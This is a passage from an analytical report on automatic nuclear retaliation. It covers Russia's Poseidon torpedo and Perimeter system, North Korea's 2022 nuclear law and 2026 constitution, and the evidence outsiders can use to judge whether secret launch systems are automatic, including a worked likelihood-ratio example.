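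An aircraft carrier would be a much harder target. Putin mentioned this use in 2018, but a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel 5,000 kilometres in the time Poseidon needs to cross an ocean. Someone would have to send the torpedo new coordinates on the way, or it would have to find and identify the carrier with its own sensors. The second option would be a much stronger form of autonomy, because software would select the target. The trade publication *Army Recognition*, which Surikova quotes, considers Poseidon better suited to targets that won't have moved after one to four days.

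Retaliation is automatic when a machine sends the launch order, however the weapon steers afterward. A state could keep strict human control over launching a highly autonomous torpedo, even one that selects its own target, or it could connect an unguided rocket to an automatic trigger.

### Release, recall and lost contact

Russia has not explained who would order the release of a Poseidon. The simplest assumption is that the usual Russian procedure applies. But according to PISM, the carrier vessels belong to the military unit that tests new submarine equipment and carries out intelligence work and seabed sabotage, so the order might travel by a different route from the one used for ballistic-missile submarines. Both carriers have crews, however, and every submarine launch that Russia has announced involved one of them.

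Perimeter might also be able to send an order to the crews of submarines carrying Poseidon, since its later versions can reportedly reach submarines. If its automatic mode exists and somebody had switched it on, a crew could in principle receive an order that no person had sent. The automation would be in the command system, and the crew would still have to launch the torpedo.

The ability to recall a weapon after launch matters more for Poseidon than for a ballistic missile. A missile arrives within about half an hour, but a Poseidon that could not be recalled might destroy a city days after a ceasefire. If it were launched at maximum range and travelled at 60 knots, it would still be more than 7,000 kilometres from its target after 24 hours. At a quieter 20 knots, the whole journey would take eleven days.

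It is not known whether anyone could stop a Poseidon strike. Surikova quotes the commentator Alexei Leonkov telling Russian media that it is impossible to "cancel the strike". He had just argued that no existing weapon could catch Poseidon, so he may have meant only that the enemy couldn't stop it. He is not an official, and his remark is poor evidence about Russian control equipment.

Physics makes recall difficult but not impossible. The very-low-frequency radio that navies use to reach submerged submarines penetrates only some tens of metres of seawater, and Poseidon is supposed to travel as deep as 1,000 metres. Extremely low frequencies go deeper, but they carry only a few characters over many minutes. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution on the "basic problems of physics" that limit communication at a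 distance with underwater drones in general. A vehicle could rise at set times to listen, but this would make it easier to find. A recall code could be very short, whereas new target coordinates and the data needed to authenticate them would be longer. The designers may also have left recall out deliberately, since an enemy who obtained the code could use it to disarm the weapon.

Poseidon's designers must at least have decided what the vehicle does when it receives no signal. A torpedo deep under water is out of contact for most of its journey, so it would never arrive if it stopped whenever it lost contact. The most likely design continues unless ordered otherwise, and it may have no means of receiving such an order. This is normal for a weapon after launch, though it feels more alarming during a four-day journey than a thirty-minute flight.

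Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told *Izvestia* that Poseidon can remain at a fixed place in the ocean on combat duty and start as soon as it receives a signal, according to ifeng. This is the closest the published accounts come to describing a launch without a crew, but it still requires a signal. A broken radio link would therefore leave the torpedo where it is, whereas the same fault could launch a nuclear attack in peacetime if the torpedo were set to start when signals stop. No published description of Poseidon includes such a setting, or any sensors for detecting that a war has begun.

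Boltenkov's arrangement would have other drawbacks. The waiting torpedo would need to stay shallow or keep an antenna near the surface to receive the signal, and it would be an unguarded nuclear weapon that another navy might find and take. Boltenkov was describing a capability of a weapon still undergoing tests, so Russia may never adopt this arrangement.

Some Russian statements encourage a more dramatic interpretation. Alexander Stepanov, of a Russian state academy, said Poseidon ensures a "guaranteed response" to any aggressor, and Leonkov said that Russians call the submarine built to carry it a "weapon of retribution". Both phrases refer to retaliation without specifying who or what would order it.

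### A weapon, a bluff or a cover story

In 2018 PISM set out three rival views of the programme. British submarine specialists thought Russia was developing the weapon, though they doubted some of the specifications. Russian émigré experts and many analysts of Russian politics thought it didn't exist. Some American and Polish experts suspected the programme was cover for something else.

The case that Poseidon is a real weapon has become stronger since then. Nilsen reports that Russia has put one new carrier, Khabarovsk, through its first sea trials, has begun a second, to be named Orenburg, and plans a third. Khabarovsk shares its basic hull design with the Borei class of ballistic-missile submarines but lacks the missile section. Building such a submarine only to support a story would be very expensive, and construction began before the public had heard the story.

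The military purpose is less obvious. Nilsen and Leonkov both describe Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first exchange of nuclear strikes. By then, as PISM points out about the earlier Soviet torpedoes, missiles would almost certainly have destroyed the naval bases that a torpedo was meant to attack. Poseidon makes more sense as a backup in case an American first strike destroys Russia's missiles or missile defences stop them, since it would then matter little if the torpedo arrived days later. Putin justified the programme by pointing to those defences, which cannot intercept a torpedo.

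The argument that Poseidon is entirely a bluff rests on the staged leak, Russia's limited money and its habit of nuclear threats. The Soviet Union practised this kind of deception. At a parade over Moscow in 1955, the air force flew the same M-4 bombers past several times, and in 1965 mock-ups of the GR-1 missile persuaded foreign analysts that it was a real weapon. But the M-4 was a real aircraft, and the deception was about how many there were. A similar bluff about Poseidon's readiness or its 100-megaton warhead is quite possible, even if the development programme is real. Calling it a bluff in the strict sense would require showing that the people making the claims knew they were false.

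Poseidon could be a bargaining chip and still be a real weapon. In 2018 PISM expected Russia to use it in negotiations over American missile defences and New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons but did not cover Poseidon. Russia and the United States extended the treaty in 2021 without Russia giving up Poseidon, and Russia has since started building another submarine to carry it. Russia may still hope to trade the weapon for something, but its spending suggests that it means to keep it.

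The cover theory draws on the submarines' other uses. Belgorod can also carry deep-sea drones, a nuclear-powered minisubmarine and a submersible power plant for a network of seabed sensors, according to The War Zone. When Russia launched Khabarovsk, its defence ministry referred to underwater weaponry "including robotic systems of various types", Janes reports, which could mean more than one kind of vehicle. Some of the suspicious experts thought the real project was a missile that would launch from the ocean floor, or a drone for hunting submarines. These other uses don't show that Poseidon is fictitious, because the navy could use the same submarine for both jobs.

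Geopolitical Monitor makes the fullest case for disbelief, but some of it is wrong or overstated. It says that a poorly shielded reactor would give off gamma radiation visible from space, but a few metres of seawater would absorb it. It also says nobody has seen Poseidon being taken to sea, despite the satellite images of 2021 and the Arctic trials. Its point about noise is better, because a vehicle moving at such speeds would be very loud and underwater listening stations could probably hear it from far away. But hearing it would not stop it, and it could travel slowly for most of the way.

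The article's most useful objection concerns control infrastructure: navigation and course correction, combat controls on the carrier, communication channels, launch procedures, test ranges and data centres. Without these, the article argues, Poseidon is "merely a hull with an engine". The port facilities and sea trials partly answer this objection. No one has publicly shown the communication and control equipment, though Russia would keep it secret whether or not it worked. If the sceptics are right that this equipment doesn't exist, Poseidon would be less useful and harder to call back once launched, but no more capable of launching itself.

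## North Korea's promise of automatic nuclear strikes

North Korea has written automatic retaliation into a public law, which its parliament passed on 8 September 2022, whereas Russia has never published the rule by which Perimeter would launch missiles. Under Article 3 of the North Korean law, if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This probably means that officers would carry out a plan that the leader, Kim Jong Un, has already approved, not that a machine would give the order. There is fairly good evidence that no machine would do so, but little evidence of what the officers' orders actually are.

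### What the clause requires

The strike follows if hostile forces have attacked and the command system is "placed in danger". This threshold is low because Kim doesn't have to be dead or out of contact, and the attack doesn't have to be nuclear. Soviet predelegation, by contrast, apparently required both lost contact and nuclear explosions. Read literally, the North Korean clause would apply if one conventional missile hit a command bunker while Kim was safe elsewhere.

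The clause doesn't specify who or what would judge that the system was in danger, or who would launch the strike. The original Korean is no clearer. Cha Du-hyeogn and Han Ki-bum quote it in *The Meaning of North Korea's New Constitution* (2026), a brief from the Asan Institute in Seoul. Like "automatically" in English, the adverb *jadongjeogeuro* can describe a machine or something that follows as a matter of course. The verb, *danhaeng*, usually describes people taking a drastic step, such as reshuffling a cabinet. This only faintly suggests human action, because official Korean uses the word for almost any bold measure.

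The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, interprets this as a prepared order to fire whatever weapons are available from chosen sites at chosen targets, without surviving leaders being expected to review it first. The plan would specify what the strike consists of but not how it starts, and it could be kept in a safe instead of on a computer.

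The same article of the law puts the nuclear forces under Kim's "monolithic command" and gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the automatic clause because Kim makes the decision beforehand, in the advance plan, and whoever carries it out later is still obeying him. Without such a plan, nobody could lawfully launch after his death, since only he may decide.

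The law also creates a "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members Kim appoints. They assist him from the decision to use nuclear weapons to its execution. *Through a Glass* treats this as a sign that humans stay in the process. It probably is, but the law gives the members no explicit role if there is no leader to assist.

### From the 2013 law to the 2022 law

The automatic clause first appeared in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. North Korea's previous nuclear law, from 2013, had none. The laws also differ in the office that holds the decision, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* by Jun Bong-geun, a former adviser to South Korea's unification minister. The 2013 law gave the decision to Kim as Supreme Commander of the army, while the 2022 law gives it to him as president of State Affairs,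 his main government post. *Through a Glass* suggests that the change may reflect problems between Kim and the military. In practice Kim decides under either law, and Jun expects the new command organisation to play only a nominal part.

The 2022 law also lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons, including an attack on the leadership, an attack that seems imminent, and a long conventional war that North Korea needs to end. In these cases the law permits a strike, but someone has to make a judgment. Only the automatic clause commits North Korea to launching. A separate rule requires the weapons to be ready to launch on an order "in any conditions and circumstances", which Jun considers a higher state of alert than most smaller nuclear powers maintain.

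Analysts disagree about how much of the law was new. NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* says the law contains North Korea's most detailed official statements on nuclear command. *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, argues that the law mostly codified what the regime had already said and done that year, and that the regime included the details about command to add credibility. If so, North Korea may have written the automatic clause partly for foreign readers, which is a reason not to treat it as a technical description, though it could still be true.

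### Did the 2026 constitution make a strike mandatory?

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if anyone killed Kim. Militarnyi's *North Korea Enshrines Nuclear Retaliation if Kim Jong Un Assassinated* opens with that claim, and Fox News quoted the supposed new rule as part of a "revised policy". But the quoted words come from the 2022 law, and the Militarnyi article places them in Article 3 of the nuclear policy law a few sentences after its opening claim.

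The reports are also less independent than they look, because they all trace back to a briefing by South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Militarnyi took its story from the Daily Mail, and Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* relied on Korea JoongAng Daily.

North Korea's parliament adopted the revised constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's Unification Ministry released the text in early May. Article 89, as translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, makes the chairman of the State Affairs Commission (another translation of Kim's title) commander of all the armed forces and gives him command authority over the nuclear forces. It also says he "may delegate" authority over the use of nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command body. Neither the article nor the rest of the translation mentions an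 attack, Kim's death or an automatic strike. The translation skips Articles 102 and 103, but they fall between the sections on parliament and on the State Affairs Commission, which would be an odd place for a launch rule.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new articles side by side. The 2023 constitution already included general military command, and the amendments added explicit nuclear command and the power to delegate.

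| | 2013 law | 2022 law | 2026 constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim's post for nuclear decisions** | Supreme Commander of the army | President of State Affairs | Chairman of the State Affairs Commission |
| **If an attack endangers command** | No automatic strike | A strike "shall" follow | No specific rule |
| **Role of the command organisation** | None | Assists Kim | Kim "may" let it use nuclear weapons |

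The institute once writes that Kim "should" delegate, which makes delegation sound like a duty, but its own table has "may", as does the Korean text that Cha and Han quote. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that North Korea's official web portal, Naenara, posted the full text of the constitution in November. According to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, South Korean press found that it was consistent with the version the ministry had obtained. The correction to the May reports therefore doesn't depend on South Korean officials alone.

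North Korea made the strike mandatory in 2022 and added an option to delegate authority in 2026. Bulin's article distinguishes the two texts, though its headline merges them. Cha and Han also distinguish them, but argue that together they create a device that would automatically start a nuclear war if the leadership were struck. Their view deserves some weight because Han was once a deputy head of South Korean intelligence. It describes the threat fairly, but the arrangement itself is not automatic, because Kim can choose whether to delegate authority.

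The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article very probably publicises wartime plans that already existed. Both could be right, because a government can plan to delegate for years before saying so. But *Quick Take* goes too far in tracing delegated authority to the 2022 law, which doesn't name anyone to receive it.

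Bulin also suggests that the changes were a response to two events earlier in 2026. American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. But the dates of the changes are uncertain. Cha and Han list revisions of the constitution in October 2024 and January 2025, and *Quick Take* suggests that the released text combines changes from several sessions. Article 89 could be older than either event, and the automatic clause certainly predates both.

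### The attack North Korea fears

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it plans to counter the North's with precise conventional strikes. Under a concept called Kill Chain, it would destroy North Korean missiles before launch if a nuclear attack seemed imminent. Under another, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would strike North Korea's leadership. *Through a Glass* points out that a new South Korean government was emphasising Kill Chain when the 2022 law appeared.

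If Kim alone could order a launch, a decapitation strike might prevent North Korea from firing even the missiles that South Korea had failed to find. The automatic clause is meant to keep South Korea from counting on this, though it might not deter anyone. Jun worries that the two countries' plans could interact dangerously, because each is prepared to strike first if it thinks the other is about to.

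A machine is also harder to build because the threat is conventional. The Soviet trigger designs relied on the effects of nuclear explosions, but a conventional missile hitting a bunker would produce no nuclear radiation and only a small local shock. A North Korean machine would have to detect a few ordinary explosions or the loss of a signal. Both are common in any war, and a power cut can interrupt a signal in peacetime. Engineers could make the machine much safer by requiring it to detect a nuclear explosion first, but it would then miss the kind of attack that North Korea expects.

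### Four readings of "automatically"

The clause could describe a machine that sends the launch order, or predelegation to officers who would decide when to act. It could also describe standing orders, a stricter form of predelegation in which officers must carry out a fixed plan when the condition arises. Or North Korea may have no such arrangement.

| Reading | What North Korea would need | What is publicly known |
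|---|---|---|
| **Machine trigger** | Sensors that recognise a conventional attack, stored codes and surviving links to the missiles | No official description of such a machine |
| **Predelegation** | Trusted officers with enough information to judge the situation, and control of the weapons | The constitution allows delegation, but it is not known whether Kim has delegated |
| **Standing orders** | A prepared plan, obedient officers and some way to learn of the attack | The 2022 law refers to a plan, and units practise nuclear counterattacks |
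| **Words alone** | Nothing beyond the published text | The text alone cannot rule this out |

*Through a Glass* calls its preferred model "automatic", but the model relies on officers to carry out a recorded or programmed order, which Kim would give to commanders when he feared an imminent attack. This report calls that a standing order.

The name "nuclear trigger" is even easier to misread. North Korean state media introduced it in March 2023 for a system that manages nuclear weapons. Cha and Han describe the system as covering the whole process from Kim's instruction to the use of the weapon. By that description, a person starts the process, so the system is automated rather than automatic.

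In April 2024 state media reported the first drill in which units with large multiple rocket launchers used this system. The units practised switching to a nuclear counterattack after a "Volcano Alert", the country's highest nuclear alarm. This is some evidence for standing orders, since the crews were rehearsing a set response to a signal. But Kim oversaw the drill himself, so it didn't test what the units would do without him. The announcement also didn't specify who could raise the alarm if he were dead.

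In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Yong-sup Han (2026), who is not the co-author of the Asan brief, describes North Korean exercises that simulated nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea. He thinks they show advanced skill in command and in checking that orders are genuine. The exercises suggest that North Korea takes the human side of launching seriously, but they are weaker evidence about wartime communications because the transmitters were not under attack.

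Communications are a problem for every version of the promise except a purely verbal one. The Institute for the Study of War argues that mobile missile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with central command. If North Korea left the plan with the command organisation, one successful attack might destroy both the people and their radios. If it instead gave each unit a copy, the plan would survive, but any unit with a broken radio might conclude that the war had started. A command missile like Perimeter's would reduce this problem, but North Korea has not shown one.

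The weapons would also have to be ready. Yong-sup Han estimates that North Korea had about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. A larger and more scattered arsenal is more likely to survive an attack, but its size doesn't show how many weapons could be fired immediately. *Through a Glass* suggests that Kim might store warheads and missiles separately, under different chains of command, and bring them together only in a crisis. If so, officers with clear orders might have nothing to launch for hours after a surprise attack.

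### Why Kim may not want to share the authority

An officer who can launch nuclear weapons without Kim can also threaten him. *Through a Glass* cites the exceptionally high turnover among Kim's senior commanders, compared with his father's and grandfather's time, as a sign that he doesn't trust them much. Naming a successor to take over nuclear command would be risky too, because the heir could become a rival. The heir would also need a separate command centre so that one strike couldn't kill both. Even then, the heir might decide not to retaliate, in the hope of surviving.

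Sharing launch authority would put Kim at risk every day he is alive, while retaliation after his death would do him no good. His enemies' belief that it would happen is what protects him, so he has a motive to publish the promise and keep the authority to himself. This is the best argument for reading the clause as a bluff. It isn't decisive, because preparing an order and keeping it in a safe takes little effort and gives its keeper no power until someone releases it.

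Kim could also wait for a crisis before handing over the order, which would fit the word "may" in Article 89. He would then risk a coup for days rather than years. But the arrangement would fail if he were killed without warning, because he would not yet have handed over the order.

*Through a Glass* describes another compromise, in which Kim would delegate only shorter-range weapons to a few elite units and keep control of the missiles that could reach Japan, Guam or the United States. This would limit the political danger but give launch authority to officers close to the fighting, who might have trouble telling an attack on the leadership from other bombardment.

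Fear of a coup could also make a machine attractive to Kim, as Horowitz and colleagues suggested about such regimes in general. But a machine can malfunction, and an accidental nuclear strike would probably bring American retaliation and the end of Kim's rule. If a permanently active machine had a one in 200 chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over twenty years would be almost one in ten. Because a conventional attack would be hard to detect reliably, Kim might well fear the machine more than his generals.

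### Which reading fits best

Standing orders fit the 2022 law best because they explain the advance plan, are compatible with Kim's sole authority, and require little special equipment. Predelegation is the next best fit. Ankit Panda, an American nuclear analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the law's wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed. Article 89 has since made that reading more plausible.

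These two readings are not sharply distinct, because a standing order that takes effect when the command system is "in danger" still requires somebody to decide whether it is. Unless Kim has secretly defined the condition much more precisely, even his strictest order would give an officer some discretion.

The evidence against a machine is mostly indirect. The law gives people a role from decision to execution, and Kim would have little need to delegate authority to a committee if a machine were going to send the order. North Korea published the threat to deter an attack, so it would have good reason to advertise a machine too, although it could be hiding one, as the Soviet Union hid Perimeter. A rough estimate might put the probability of a machine at no more than 5% and that of standing orders at a little over 50%, with predelegation accounting for most of the rest.

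If standing orders exist, "automatically" is not necessarily a bluff. It could mean what it would have meant under Norway's mobilisation directive of 1949. "Immediately" is more doubtful, because it would be false if Kim keeps the warheads locked away from the missiles.

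## How outsiders can judge whether a secret system is automatic

No foreign inspector is known to have examined Perimeter or a North Korean command post, so any estimate of how automatic these systems are depends on indirect evidence, such as missile tracks and the memories of retired generals. Most of this evidence concerns sending launch orders and firing missiles, which both large nuclear powers have already partly automated, and very little concerns the decision to launch.

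### Tests, images, signals and exercises

Radars and infrared satellites can track a missile test from start to finish, so tests are good evidence about firing and, when one missile relays an order to another, about transmission. They don't show whether a person or a machine started the sequence, and this limits what outsiders can learn from the Soviet test of November 1984. If the second missile always leaves its silo the same number of seconds after the first, a machine probably fires it, but that timing doesn't show how the decision to launch the first missile was made. A government could also have an officer press a button on schedule and then announce that a computer had done it.

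Outsiders can also miss a test or fail to understand it. Nikolai Kravets, a retired general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that the Soviet Union had hidden two mobile missile projects of the 1960s so well that NATO never gave them names. One of the missiles had exploded in a test in 1968.

Satellite images show roads, antennas, silos and heaps of excavated rock. They can reveal where the transmission and firing equipment is and how well protected it seems, but analysts may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate image. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet analysts saw in images that American missile silos had weak covers and stood close together. They concluded that the missiles were for a first strike, because nobody would expect such vulnerable missiles to survive an attack. But according to Hines, the two sides measured vulnerability differently. Soviet planners meant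 to destroy silos with ground-level explosions, while the Americans based their calculations on explosions in the air, and each side seems to have assumed that the other used the same method. American war plans did include an option to strike first on warning of an attack, so the Soviet fear had some basis, but the silos were poor evidence for it. Governments can also mislead analysts by putting up dummy antennas and mock-up missiles, or hide sensitive work under a roof.

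Intercepted signals can provide evidence of how warnings and orders are transmitted. Listeners might notice a burst of unusual traffic when leaders send a preliminary command, or hear an officer confirm a warning before anyone passes it on. A confirmation in every exercise would be some evidence of a human step, but its absence would mean little, because the officer might use a buried cable. Modern signals can also be hard to detect. A Soviet admiral, Lobov, once shadowed an American fleet on manoeuvres and could not pick up any radio traffic, which helped convince a Soviet weapons specialist that the navy needed similar equipment. A government that expects eavesdroppers can also transmit dummy orders, and a coded launch order looks the same whether a person or a machine sent it.

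Exercises show which units take part and in what order they act, so they give outsiders evidence closer to the launch decision. But the most informative moment may happen indoors, where outsiders cannot see it. Hines notes that American analysts might have known that the Soviet Union held a large strategic exercise in 1972, but could not have known how frightened Brezhnev was when he had to press the button. Records of exercises can also mislead. In the early 1990s some analysts read East German documents on Warsaw Pact manoeuvres as proof of a plan to use nuclear weapons first. The BDM researchers thought these analysts had confused first use with pre-emption, striking an enemy that is already preparing to launch.

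Exercises also tend to understate automation, because armed forces have good reason to keep people at the controls when live missiles are nearby, even if the plan for a real war leaves them out. A drill in which officers operate the system is therefore only weak evidence against an automatic mode.

### Public texts, witnesses and archives

Laws and speeches are the only evidence that routinely addresses the launch decision, and the easiest to fake. Even a text written for a country's own officers may not reflect its plans. Hines found two Soviet textbooks on tactics from 1966, edited by the same general. The public one dealt mainly with nuclear war, while the secret one was entirely about fighting with conventional weapons under the threat of an enemy nuclear strike. A foreigner who read only the public one would have thought the army favored nuclear weapons more than it did.

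Official silence is also hard to interpret. Hines offers two reasons why the Soviet Union might have kept quiet about an automatic system, even though a secret one may seem pointless as a deterrent. The General Staff may have feared that the Americans would develop countermeasures. More importantly, Soviet leaders insisted that any nuclear attack would bring an immediate and massive response, and acknowledging a machine for retaliating after they were dead would have implied that the response might come late. If Hines is right, Soviet silence is only slight evidence that no such machine existed.

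Interviews can show how a launch decision is made, because an interviewer can ask who had to turn which key. But witnesses may forget or stay loyal to old employers, and each knows only what he was allowed to know. Hines asked everyone the same questions where possible and returned to the best informed over several years. He still depended on his witnesses more than he would have liked. Two of them, Kataev and Surikov, helped him arrange interviews and work out who had held real power, yet they contradicted each other about Perimeter's automatic trigger. He also regarded his surprise at some details as a form of validation, which is a weak test because an invented detail can be just as surprising. Memoirs have the same faults, and readers can't ask follow-up questions. Memoirists also choose what to cover, so a memoir that doesn't mention an automatic mode is very weak evidence that none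 existed.

Archives are the best source on standing orders, but the records can stay secret for decades. *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) gave the public its first documentary proof that top American commanders in the early 1960s had advance permission from the president to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) presents evidence that one set of these instructions required American forces to strike both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whoever was responsible. President Johnson changed the instructions in 1968, after his national security adviser had called the situation dangerous.

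This was as drastic as North Korea's clause on automatic strikes, and it stayed secret for 44 years after Johnson changed it. Even a Soviet analyst with perfect photographs of every American missile would have found no sign of it.

An archive can also hold a genuine document that nobody obeyed. In 1969 the Soviet leadership adopted a policy of investing in missiles that could survive an attack. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, disagreed. When an official came to his country house for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours. He eventually signed, then used his position to delay the work for years. Similarly, a signed order to build an automatic launch system would be strong evidence of a plan, but not of a working system.

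### What two million procurement documents show

Procurement records are tenders, contracts, drawings and delivery lists. In May 2025 Danwatch and the German magazine Der Spiegel published an analysis of more than two million of them, the best example so far of what such records can and can't reveal. Meduza's *Behind closed blast doors* reports that the Russian parliament had tightened the rules on military contracts in December 2020, and that the Defence Ministry had set up a closed database for approved companies. Officials at construction firms still kept putting secret papers into the old public databases. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach* reports that the journalists found sensitive blueprints attached to tenders as late as mid-2024.

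The documents included hundreds of drawings of missile bases near Yasny, in the Orenburg region, where two regiments operate the Avangard, a nuclear-armed hypersonic glider. The builders had flattened some sites and rebuilt them with new barracks, control centres, watchtowers and several kilometres of tunnels. The drawings show which buildings the tunnels connect, where the control rooms and weapons cabinets are, and in some cases where each camera should go. Other papers cover power, water, ventilation and computer systems. Hans Kristensen, who directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, said analysts had previously seen these bases only from above, and could now "get inside the buildings and all the way underground".

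Everyday details may be the most useful evidence of whether a system is automatic. The records show where soldiers eat, sleep and wash, and list their treadmills, chess sets and signs with rules for shoe care, so people were plainly expected to live there. If Russia ever replaced a duty crew with a machine, changes in its orders for beds and kitchens might reveal it before satellite images did. But these details don't show which decisions the crew is allowed to make.

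The records also leave out the most sensitive places. Der Spiegel pointed out that no blueprints of the bunkers holding the warheads were public. *Russian nuclear facilities discovered exposed on the Internet*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), notes that the investigation doesn't specify how closely the builders followed the plans. The surviving papers are the ones that officials thought harmless or handled carelessly. Contracts for launch software would probably have gone through the closed database, so their absence from the public records is almost no evidence that the software doesn't exist.

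An analyst could easily mistake ordinary security equipment for part of an automatic launch system. According to Meduza, the security equipment at the bases includes sensors for seismic activity and radioactivity, which Perimeter's detectors supposedly also measure to recognise a nuclear attack. But a seismic sensor near a fence can detect footsteps or digging, and a radiation detector is an ordinary precaution where people work near warheads. An analyst would need a drawing showing where a sensor's cable went to link it to an automatic launch.

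Russia may have exposed the documents deliberately. Western intelligence services told Der Spiegel that the exposure was surprising, but that Moscow wants some transparency to show that it has the weapons. Leaving real documents about impressive buildings in public and hiding the rest would be much easier than forging two million papers, down to the shoe-care signs. The Defence Ministry did not reply when the journalists asked whether the exposure was a security breach.

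The documents are especially valuable because official information is now scarce. Under the New START treaty, Russia gave the United States totals for its deployed strategic forces, from which analysts could work out the details. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) write that Russia has not provided these data since September 2022, and that they now supplement the old figures with news reports, industry publications and Defence Ministry videos. The Russian state controls or influences many of these sources. The loss of the treaty data matters less for judging automation than for counting warheads, because the totals did not show who or what would give a launch order.

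### Evidence that would be telling

Outsiders can see hardware, at least in principle, but they can't see a software setting or a standing order, and either can change overnight. Even an inspector whom Russia invited into the bunker would learn only how the equipment was set that day. Any attempt to check a pledge of human control has the same problem. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said in its 2026 yearbook that there is growing uncertainty about the extent to which states are adding AI to nuclear command systems.

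A wiring diagram showing a circuit from nuclear-explosion detectors to the launch transmitter, with no key or button in between, would nearly prove that an automatic mode existed. The diagram would have to cover the whole circuit, because one manual switch anywhere along it would make the system automated rather than automatic. It would also have to show what technicians had installed, rather than a rejected design like Surikov's.

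If duty crews permanently left a command post that continued to operate, that would be strong evidence that the automatic mode was on, since nobody would be there to take the last step. A short absence during repairs wouldn't count. Analysts would also have to rule out that the officers had moved and were doing the same job by remote control.

A third kind of evidence would be a test in which simulated explosions and a cut telephone line led to a launch without any human act. This would show that the automatic mode worked, but not that leaders ever used it outside the test range. The test would be convincing only if it were documented by inside evidence, such as a log of every command with its time and sender. An instruction manual for the duty officers could be nearly as informative. If it explained how to maintain the equipment and report faults but contained no procedure for authorising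 a launch, the officers' job would probably be to look after the system rather than to decide whether it fired.

### A worked example

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To apply it, one turns an estimate into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability. If p is the estimate before the evidence arrives and R is the ratio:

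new odds = R × p / (1 − p)

new estimate = new odds / (1 + new odds)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an expert sees a 40 per cent chance that some country's command system has an automatic mode. A developer of the system then writes that it has one, much as General Khalin did about Perimeter. The expert thinks such a statement is only three times as likely if the mode exists as if it doesn't, because developers may boast or use words loosely. The odds rise from 0.67 to 2, and the estimate from 40 to 67 per cent.

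The same expert puts the probability that the mode is switched on in peacetime at 5 per cent. The developer's statement has a ratio of only 1.2 for this claim, so the estimate rises to about 6 per cent. The ratio is this low on the assumption that developers would be more reluctant to write about a mode in daily use than about one held in reserve. If they were equally willing to write about both, the estimate would rise to about 8 per cent, because the statement makes it more likely that the mode exists at all.

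New concrete at the bunker has a ratio near 1 for both claims, because a government would want to protect its command post whether officers or machines ran it. Even a large amount of concrete therefore changes neither estimate. The permanent removal of the duty crew is more telling, with ratios of 5 and 10 in the table.

| Evidence | "An automatic mode exists" (40% before) | "It is switched on in peacetime" (5% before) |
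|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | 67% | 6% |
| New concrete | 40% | 5% |
| Duty crew removed for good | 77% | 34% |

Each row starts from the original estimates. An expert can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence together if the evidence is independent, but reports about secret systems often aren't. If a newspaper repeats the developer's statement and the expert mistakes this for a second source, the expert would multiply by three again and raise the first estimate to 86 per cent. A pure repetition adds no information, so its correct ratio is 1. A leader's public boast may also have a ratio close to 1, if the leader would have made it whether or not it was true.

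The ratios are guesses. If the ratio for the developer's statement were 1.5, the first estimate would rise only to 50 per cent, and if it were 6, to 80 per cent. Two experts who disagree about a ratio can use the calculation to find exactly where they differ, though it can't settle the disagreement. Raising the estimate for the second claim from 5 per cent to an even chance would take a combined ratio of 19, and hardly anything published about Perimeter comes near that.

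### Biases and the lessons of the Cold War

Hines compared what American analysts believed about Soviet strategy with what Soviet officials later told him. The analysts had understood the Soviet Union's basic aims fairly well, including its wish to avoid a nuclear war, but they were much worse at explaining why it built the weapons it did. For example, it had more missiles than silos, and American intelligence thought the extra ones were for reloading during a long nuclear war. Kataev told Hines about a factory director who had asked Dmitry Ustinov, Grechko's successor as defence minister, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. The director replied, "How will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took the missiles.

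That anecdote is a good reason not to infer a grand plan from thousands of orders for a bunker, but it doesn't prove that industry drove the whole build-up. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the BDM study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence on the size of the forces.

The Soviet Union strengthened its silos and shortened the time needed to launch largely so that it could retaliate, but many American analysts mistook both for preparation to fight a nuclear war or strike first. Outsiders could interpret a hardened command post with automatic equipment in either way.

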